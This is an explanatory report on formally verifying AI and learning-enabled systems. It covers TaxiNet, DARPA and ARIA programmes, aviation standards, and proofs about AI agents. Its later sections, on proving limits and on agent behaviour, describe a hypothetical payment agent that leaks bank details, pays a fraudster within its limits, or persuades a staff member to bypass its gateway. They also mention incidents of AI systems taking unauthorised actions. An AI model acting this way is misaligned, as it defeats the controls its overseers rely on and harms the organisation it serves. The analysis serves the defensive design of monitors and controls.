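Boeing's experimental taxiing system has become the standard test case for these methods. A camera on the wing films the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* describes a version with 24 layers. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes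 a taxiing network from an industrial partner with around 100 layers and more than two million parameters. Each image it processes contains 216,000 input values, compared with five for the ACAS Xu networks.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) avoids this difficulty by shrinking the problem. The researchers reduced each image to 8 by 16 values and trained a network with only 32 ReLUs, partly so that Marabou could verify it faster. They tried it on a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s. Proof is practical at that size, but a theorem about this network doesn't apply to the one with two million parameters.

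*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) keeps the full-size pictures and works backwards from the unsafe states to find the starting positions that lead to them. The researchers used a grid of 101 positions across the runway, 101 along it and 101 headings, just over a million points. At each point, a flight simulator supplied the picture the camera would take, and the network's response determined where the aircraft went next.

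The analysis found that success depended heavily on where along the runway the aircraft started. It also traced failures to the camera's position on the right wing, which gave the network an uneven view of the two sides of the centre line. Checking small changes to individual photographs would probably have missed this fault in the design of the whole system. But the method doesn't prove that the remaining positions are safe. The simulator supplied pictures for particular conditions, such as a morning, and the grid leaves gaps of 22 cm across the runway and 1.5 m along it.

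Boeing also worked with university researchers to find and repair failures. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a toolkit called VerifAI to search simulated conditions for cases in which the aircraft strayed from the line. They grouped the failures, confirmed their causes with further tests and used what they learned to retrain the network. The new network no longer had several of the failures and performed better overall. This may be the most useful result of the TaxiNet studies for a developer, but a search can't show that no failures remain.

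### The Assured Autonomy trials

Much of the early work on Boeing's system belonged to Assured Autonomy, a programme that DARPA (2017) announced in August 2017. Its goal was "continual assurance", which means that engineers provide provisional evidence of safety at the design stage and the system keeps checking that evidence in operation. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on three trials at the end of an 18-month first phase:

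| Vehicle | Organisations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Small test aircraft | Boeing, Collins, SGT and the University of California, Berkeley | It steered round an obstacle, and stopped when something obscured or disturbed its camera |
| Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle | HRL Laboratories and an Army vehicle centre | It followed a planned path and avoided obstacles |
| Undersea vehicle | Northrop Grumman, Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania | It inspected equipment on the seafloor without having a map |

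The aircraft trial directly tested runtime assurance. When its monitor detected an unusual input, an "eyes-closed" safety kernel chose a response that didn't rely on the camera. Stopping is an excellent backup on a taxiway. A blocked lens is also one of the easier faults to detect, because the picture looks nothing like the training data, but a clear picture that the network misreads is harder to detect.

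Collins Aerospace worked on the programme with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and Kestrel Institute, a research contractor in California. The team wrote contracts for learned components and built tools to generate monitors. It tested a monitor on Boeing's taxiing platform by putting a simulated defect into the network, and the monitor intervened in time. Like DeepMind's test with old bugs put back into Signal, this test would have been stronger if someone outside the team had chosen the defect.

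HRL went further towards proof on the Army vehicle. Its network sorted laser measurements into ground and obstacles, and DARPA reports that HRL verified it against mathematical correctness properties. DARPA doesn't name those properties, so readers can't judge how much they cover. HRL also supplied a monitor that measures how far the vehicle departs from its mathematical model. A proof about the model stops applying once the vehicle behaves differently, for example on ice.

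DARPA did not report how many test runs each vehicle made or how often the systems raised false alarms or missed faults. Its programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work remained before the technology would be ready for real-world use. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still listed the programme in May 2022 in *Assured Autonomy* (2022). DARPA's page, also titled *Assured Autonomy*, gives no end date and directs readers to a public website for the tools. The programme produced usable software and several good studies of one taxiing system, but DARPA hasn't published evidence that any military service has adopted the results on an operational vehicle.

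### ANSR and CLARA

DARPA's next programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), is meant to reduce the mistakes that make a monitor switch to the backup. Retraining may not remove these mistakes, so ANSR's researchers combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies explicit rules to facts.

Suppose a drone's network reports a lorry on a road in one picture, nothing in the next, and the lorry further on in the third. A rule that vehicles don't vanish lets the system infer that a tree hid the lorry in the second picture. Engineers can read and check the rule, though they can't read the network's weights. But the rule may also repeat an error. If the first report was a shadow, the system will wrongly infer that there was a lorry.

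DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists SRI, Collins, Vanderbilt and Berkeley as the teams that were to develop both the algorithms and a framework for assurance. Systems & Technology Research, a contract research company, was to design realistic uses, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory was to evaluate the results. Galois is not listed. The plan was to start in computer games and finish with a fully autonomous surveillance mission in a live exercise at a military site.

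DARPA budgeted about $46.6 million for ANSR over financial years 2023 to 2026, according to figures in Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025). Funding fell from $19 million in 2025 to $4 million in 2026, which the company's analyst took as a sign that the programme was nearly complete. DARPA does not appear to have published results from the live exercise.

Other research gives ANSR's idea qualified support. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) compares networks with built-in reasoning to purely neural ones on several tasks. Built-in reasoning helped assurance where the logic of the task was already known, where the inputs grew more complex, and where the network with reasoning was much better at the task to begin with. The first condition holds for adding handwritten numbers, which follows the rules of arithmetic,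 but not for driving through a crowd, because there are no established rules for how pedestrians behave.

CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) is newer and more theoretical. DARPA invited proposals in February 2026. According to an amendment, DARPA (2026) planned to make awards by 16 June and start work on 22 June. The two phases last 15 and 9 months, so the programme should end in mid-2028 if it kept to that schedule. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) caps each award at $2 million. DARPA does not appear to have announced the winners.

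*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), the programme manager's briefing to bidders, defines assurance as the ability to verify a system's outputs by automatic proof and explain them clearly to people. Each team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of logical reasoning, and add a second kind of machine learning in the later phase. The combined system must be fully verifiable and make no more errors than the best existing system, and its computing time must not rise too steeply as the problem grows.

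That last requirement is difficult because a system needs 2^600 numbers to give a probability for every combination of 600 true-or-false statements. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2^10, or 61,440. This reduction requires the groups to be independent, but fog could affect the camera readings in all of them at once.

One of Grosof's examples is a weapon system with a built-in rule not to attack a target too close to a school bus. A proof could establish that the system never approves such an attack when it has detected a bus there. But a network has to recognise the bus, and if it fails to, the system can follow its rule, produce a valid proof of its decision and still attack. The logical proof alone would not reveal this failure, but an evaluator could catch it because CLARA's measures include the combined system's reliability on difficult cases.

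### Aviation rules for machine learning

A company that wants to sell a civil aircraft has to persuade a regulator as well as a research agency. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a list of concerns from the engineering standards body SAE International, explains why the industry can't reliably use its existing standards for AI. Under DO-178C, for instance, engineers trace code back to written requirements, but nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement.

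EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has developed the concept of learning assurance to fill this gap. It covers the evidence that a developer has found and corrected errors in the training process and that the network works well enough on new inputs. In 2023 EASA and Collins published a joint study of how formal methods could supply some of that evidence. It used the example of a network that estimates the remaining life of a bearing, similar to the networks Collins supplied to the verification competition. The study supports using proof to establish robustness and similar properties of such networks. It is much less useful for networks that process camera images, and it did not change any rules.

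EASA published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024 and planned a third, according to Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. On 10 November 2025, as part of formal rulemaking, it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The specifications respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that they form a general framework and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to write it into the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA still presented the specifications as a proposal.

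The industry is writing its own standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce it, and it will be numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee then hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a US Federal Aviation Administration meeting. It missed that date, and in late October 2026 the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with publication due on 31 December.

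| Document | Status in late 2026 | Use for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-333 | In use | Cover the ordinary software around it |
| EASA's guidance, issue 2 | Published | Helps a developer prepare a case for EASA |
| EASA's detailed specifications | Proposed | None until EASA adopts them |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | None until publication and acceptance by regulators |

EUROCAE expects to supplement the published standard in June 2027 with supporting information, worked examples of its use, and an analysis of its gaps for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Regulators must also decide whether to accept the standard as a way of meeting their rules.

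At present, a company can use DO-333 to get certification credit for proofs about the parts of an aircraft that don't learn, such as the monitor, switching rule and backup controller, just as it would for other software. No published aviation standard says which tests a proof about the network itself may replace, so the company would have to agree this with the regulator for each project. Military services certify their own aircraft, but Collins points out that their procurement processes refer to the civil ones, so the delay affects defence suppliers too.

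To certify the drone, its maker could seek credit for a proof that the monitor calculates the 13 m correctly and always switches control to the backup in time. The regulator would still ask for measurements of the brakes, the delay and the distance sensor, and for a reason to believe that the sensor can detect every wall the drone is likely to meet.

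## Whether proof can assure general-purpose AI

The maker of a drone can at least write down what it must not hit, but a general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot or an agent that does office work, has no fixed task, and its users ask for things its developers never considered. Some researchers still want mathematical guarantees for such systems, and the British and American governments have funded work towards them.

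### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, a software engineer, and a group of prominent AI researchers proposed an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. Two of the group, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, explained it in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*. Together with a rule about deployment from a British research programme, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

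1. Experts can write a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world, and can state how uncertain it is.
2. People can agree on a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier can produce a certificate proving that the system meets the specification in that model, and anyone can check the certificate.
4. Developers let the system act only when it has such a certificate.
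5. So the risk of unacceptable harm stays below a known number.

The method is appealing because nobody has to trust the AI or understand its weights. A more capable AI makes it more useful, because that AI can find certificates that weaker systems miss. The verifier can also check one output at a time instead of the whole network. If an AI plans deliveries of medicine, a checker can confirm that no hospital runs out in the model of those deliveries, without knowing how the AI made the plan.

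A small example shows what a certificate might look like. An AI system controls a pump that empties a flooded chamber. The water starts 10 cm deep and spills over at 20 cm. According to the world model, each minute the level falls by 1 cm with probability 3/4 or rises by 1 cm with probability 1/4, whatever happened before. The job ends when the chamber is dry. The specification allows a spill in at most 1 job in 50,000.

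The certificate is a formula that gives each depth x a danger score, V(x) = 3^(x − 20). Anyone can check it by hand:

- The score is never negative, and at 20 cm it is 1.
- A fall of 1 cm divides the score by 3, and a rise multiplies it by 3. The average score a minute later is 3/4 × V/3 + 1/4 × 3V = V, so on average the score does not grow.
- The score starts at 3^−10, about 1/59,000. Every spill contributes a score of 1 to the average, so the chance of a spill cannot exceed 1 in 59,000.

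Mathematicians call this a supermartingale certificate. For complicated systems, finding a suitable formula is much harder than checking it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for the British programme, Ammann proposes training neural networks to serve as the formula and having a small trusted program check it.

### What the public money has paid for

Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI at ARIA, the British agency that also funds Galois's Metron tests. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. The work began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027.

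The original plan had three parts. Mathematicians would create languages and tools for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA (2025) planned to give a non-profit organisation a single grant of £18 million to build AI that could use these languages and tools. Other teams would test the results on problems such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped these tests would persuade people of the fourth premise, that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

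ARIA chose 22 teams, most of them at universities, to work on the theory. Ohad Kammar's team at Edinburgh works on the core mathematical representation, and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham works on certificates like the one for the pump. Galois, Kestrel and Collins are not among the 22. Together the teams are to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages. In May 2026 Ammann still described such a definition as a goal of the programme. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice, gives £14.2 million as the budget for turning the theory into software and interfaces. ARIA also funds six teams from fields such as economics and law to study how specifications can reflect what society wants.

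The most concrete result ARIA describes comes from HASH, a start-up that studies medicine supply chains. HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified where safeguarded AI might help. This work is useful preparation, but it does not guarantee anything about a working system.

ARIA then cancelled the £18 million grant and moved the money to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon gain the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. He also thought he would probably have turned down every applicant.

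It later dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems and chose cybersecurity instead. ARIA said that advances in AI had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a person who runs the same model without it. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme's leaders therefore no longer rely on the fourth premise.

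The new call offers £20 million. Each successful "Blue Team" gets about £2.5–3.5 million to build security software with machine-checked proofs, relying heavily on AI. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each system. By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In early December ARIA was still inviting proposals.

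Dalrymple's preferred demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used dedicated wires now cross the internet. Safeguarded AI has come to resemble DARPA's HACMS programme, but with AI doing the proofs. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ) programme concerns what an AI system can do, not whether its effects are safe. It aims to test whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee when a capability will appear and when it won't. DARPA says that current tests resemble quizzes for people, and that a model may answer differently when someone rewords a question. When the agency invited proposals in June 2024, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for ways to guarantee the performance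 and accuracy* reported that no methods for guaranteeing AI capabilities existed.

Some AIQ teams write theories that predict how a model will perform, and others test the predictions on full-size models. The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract for testing. Its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the company's MAGNET testing toolkit and a workshop paper on "evaluation cards", which record what a developer claims about a system and under what conditions.

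Suppose a theory guarantees that a model will answer at least 90% of reworded arithmetic questions correctly. If Kitware tries 10,000 and the model gets 84% right, the theory is almost certainly wrong, while a score of 93% would be consistent with it in this one test. Even a correct theory of this kind would describe average performance, so it would offer little protection against an opponent who looks for questions the model gets wrong. DARPA does not appear to have published results from the theory teams.

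### When the world model is wrong

The pump's certificate depends on the assumption that the chance of a rise is 1/4. If heavy rain increases that chance to 2/5, the risk of a spill jumps from 1 in 59,000 to about 1 in 59. The proof is still correct, but it assumes drier conditions than the chamber now has.

Supporters of the approach reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Ammann wants languages that can handle both known and unknown probabilities. For the pump, engineers could prove a bound that holds whenever the chance of a rise is at most 2/5. The score 1.5^(x − 20) works for all these probabilities, but it limits the risk only to about 1 in 58, a bound roughly a thousand times weaker than before. The pump would no longer meet its specification, and the engineers would have to buy a stronger one or find out more about the rain.

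The same difficulty affects any numerical guarantee. If experts think there is a 1% chance that their model is badly wrong, the total risk may be about 1%, even if the certified risk is one in a billion.

Dodds, whose 2024 talk covered guaranteed safe AI, had three doubts about using probabilities this way: how anyone would calculate with them at scale, how engineers would check the models against the real world over time, and whether such reasoning holds against an adversary. An attacker who can open a valve above the chamber will wait until the water is already high rather than open it at random.

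A monitor can help with the first two kinds of error, a bad estimate and a change in the weather. If the water rises in eight of ten minutes, the monitor can report that this had only about a 1 in 2,400 chance under the model. The water would then be at 16 cm, which leaves time to act. Ammann's plan includes this kind of monitoring. To guard against the attacker, the engineers would need a proof that holds whatever he does, or a lock on the valve.

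A chatbot affects the world mostly through the people who read its answers. A world model for a chatbot would have to predict how those people react to advice, flattery or a false rumour, and what they do next. No existing model of people is nearly as reliable as a model of water in a chamber.

### What people know how to specify

Dodds ranks seven kinds of system by how hard they are to specify. Systems lower on his list are more complex and ambiguous, and their users disagree more about what they should do. They are also more open to the world, so engineers can't draw a clear boundary around them. The table follows his order, and the second column adds the evidence available in late 2026.

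| System | What people have proved |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic algorithm | Whole algorithms, in code that AWS runs |
| Operating system | Small kernels such as seL4 |
| Document format | Parsers for simple formats, but not for all of PDF |
| Physical system, such as a nuclear reactor | Parts of the control software, and small models of a vehicle |
| Web browser | That some libraries of the kind browsers use won't crash |
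| AI tool for making chemicals | No known proof of safety |
| General conversational AI | No known proof of safety |

In 2024 Dodds said that industry had examples of only the top two. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, but the largest results, on code libraries and on Signal, still concern crashes and encryption.

In an article for Galois, he explains why cheaper proofs may not greatly expand what can be verified. He imagines aliens who will spare humanity only if it delivers a verified version of GCC, a large C compiler, within a year. He thinks people could do it with enough money and mathematicians, because they could follow CompCert's example, so he calls the task "merely expensive". He considers a verified web browser difficult because nobody could say in formal terms what a browser is.

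Dodds's hypothesis is that any system with a good formal specification can be verified, but at a high cost. If he is right, the third premise of guaranteed safe AI is the least doubtful, and the world model and the specification are the weak points. Neural networks are an exception to his hypothesis, though. Engineers can define local robustness exactly and still fail to prove it for a large network, so the third premise is also a weak point for guarantees about a large language model itself. Checking each output separately avoids this problem if someone can specify what a good output is.

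### A chemical tool that must not harm people

Dodds illustrates the lower part of his ranking with an AI tool for chemical synthesis and the rule "Do not generate chemicals that harm humans". One could model the harmful chemicals and prove that a guard program rejects all of them. This is easy for a list of 1,000 banned molecules, because the guard only has to look up each molecule. But the theorem would cover only those 1,000, and an AI that designs molecules may produce a poison that nobody has listed.

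To cover new molecules, the world model would have to include chemistry and human biology in enough detail to predict how the body absorbs a substance, what the substance turns into and how the organs respond. It would also need probabilities to account for differences between people.

The model would also have to cover mixtures. Household bleach and ammonia both have ordinary uses, but together they give off toxic gas. A tool that can recommend 1,000 chemicals can recommend 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three, even ignoring amounts and temperatures. Nobody could test them all, so Dodds says the model needs a compositional theory, a way to derive the dangers of a combination from facts about its parts.

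Scientists may one day supply such a model, perhaps with the help of AI. "Harm" would still be hard to define, because its meaning depends partly on law and social convention. Doctors give chemotherapy drugs to patients who might otherwise die, even though the drugs damage healthy cells. Paracetamol relieves headaches but can destroy the liver at higher doses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies have used it as a weapon. A formal definition would have to account for dose, purpose and consent. It would also need a threshold for acceptable risk, which chemistry alone cannot determine.

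Ammann suggests measuring harm against what would happen if the system did nothing. The specification would then limit how much the system's action could raise the probability of a bad outcome. This works well for chemotherapy, because an untreated patient may be worse off. It works less well for a pesticide that saves a harvest but makes a few farm workers ill, because someone has to decide whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Ammann's plan leaves such choices to the people affected and supports research on how they could deliberate and bargain over them. Good procedures would make the choice more legitimate, but two countries could still set different thresholds and so disagree about whether the same tool is safe.

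Most buyers would do better to narrow the task. A tool that only chooses among 50 well-studied solvents for cleaning pipes needs data on those substances and their mixtures, along with exposure limits that a regulator may already have set. Most of the applications that Ammann lists, such as vaccine supply and railway signalling, have similarly clear limits. However, the guarantee stops applying as soon as a user asks the tool for anything else.

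AI could also help to write specifications. Dodds considers this plausible, and ARIA is paying for interfaces that would show experts the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a draft. For the chemical tool, an assistant might prompt experts to decide whether a drug with a 1% risk of liver damage counts as harmful. This could save experts a lot of time. But the original argument was attractive because nobody had to trust the AI, and a proof checker can't detect that an AI has left a poison out of the definition of harm. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit of AI depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are, and she treats it as an open question whether advanced models will remain steerable until 2030.

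### Proving the code an AI writes

Much of the confusion about "provably safe AI" comes from treating four different claims as one: that an AI's code is correct, that the computers it runs on are secure, that it can't exceed certain limits, and that it behaves well. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent writes a program to process invoices, and an engineer wants to prove that the program never pays the same invoice twice.

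The evidence that this can work is strong. In the study of 123 libraries, Claude repaired faulty code and proved that its repairs would not crash, although people had written most of the code. Galois' *AI + formal methods* lists projects in which AI agents generate parsers or help turn C into safe Rust, but gives no measurements. ARIA's Blue Teams should show whether such methods can produce security software that people use in practice.

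An engineer can rely on the proof, which doesn't reveal the AI's intentions, as long as the specification covers everything that matters. A program that pays each invoice once but also sends the hospital's bank details to a stranger would satisfy the theorem about double payments. An engineer who doesn't trust the AI would also have to specify what the program may send, and to whom.

### Proving the infrastructure it runs on

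The hospital could run the agent in one partition of a computer and keep patient records in another, with seL4 separating them. The isolation theorem behind the HACMS helicopter's camera test holds for any program, including a highly capable AI.

However, seL4's assumption about devices with direct access to memory is hard to meet here. Large AI models run on many graphics processors, which normally have such access, and rely on complicated drivers and network equipment. Nobody appears to have published a proof that covers all of this. A hospital could more easily isolate a small program that passes the agent's requests to the outside world than isolate the data centre that runs the model.

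Isolation also can't stop the agent from misusing a channel the hospital leaves open, and a payment agent needs a channel to the bank.

### Proving limits on its actions

A gateway between the agent and the bank could block any payment above £1,000 and allow no more than 20 payments a day. An engineer could then prove that the agent never spends more than £20,000 a day. Without the daily limit, the agent could pay out £50,000 in 50 permitted payments. The gateway applies the principle of runtime assurance to office work. Intervening is usually safer here than in an aircraft, because refusing a payment is less dangerous than stopping an engine.

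The program that AWS verified for its own access decisions shows that proofs about permissions can work at a very large scale. The public evidence is weaker for gateways built for AI agents. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that NCC Group, a security firm, evaluated 72 claims about a British product in 2026. The firm found none unmet and had doubts in one area, accessibility. Its evaluation was an expert assessment rather than a proof, and covered only one version of the product.

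The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim guidance in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. The guidance recommends a separate identity for each agent, no network access by default and a way to halt agents immediately. Earlier guidance, which the Centre wrote with agencies in four other countries, calls for a central point that decides on every action an agent takes. Engineers could turn much of this into formal specifications, and a small program that made the central decisions would be a good candidate for proof.

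The hospital would still have to choose the right limits. The agent could pay a fraudster £20,000 a day while staying within them. It could also email an employee and persuade them to make a larger payment by hand, which would bypass the gateway.

### Proving that its behaviour is good

The hospital most wants to know that the agent will pay what it should and nothing else. Nobody has published a proof of this kind for a general-purpose AI system. Such a proof would need a definition of good behaviour from the bottom of Dodds's ranking, and either a way to analyse billions of weights or a reliable check on every output. The transformers in the verification competition are far smaller and perform far simpler tasks. AIQ might eventually predict how often an agent makes mistakes, but a low average error rate would not rule out a disastrous payment.

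In 2024 Dodds saw a wide gap between plausible uses of guaranteed safe AI and "science fiction", and found almost no tools for things that are hard to specify. He called for urgent experiments. As a first experiment, the hospital could require every payment to match a purchase order and a signed delivery note. Engineers know how to specify that rule and prove that a system follows it, and it would prevent many frauds. But an agent that also writes the purchase orders could follow the rule and still buy beds the hospital doesn't need.
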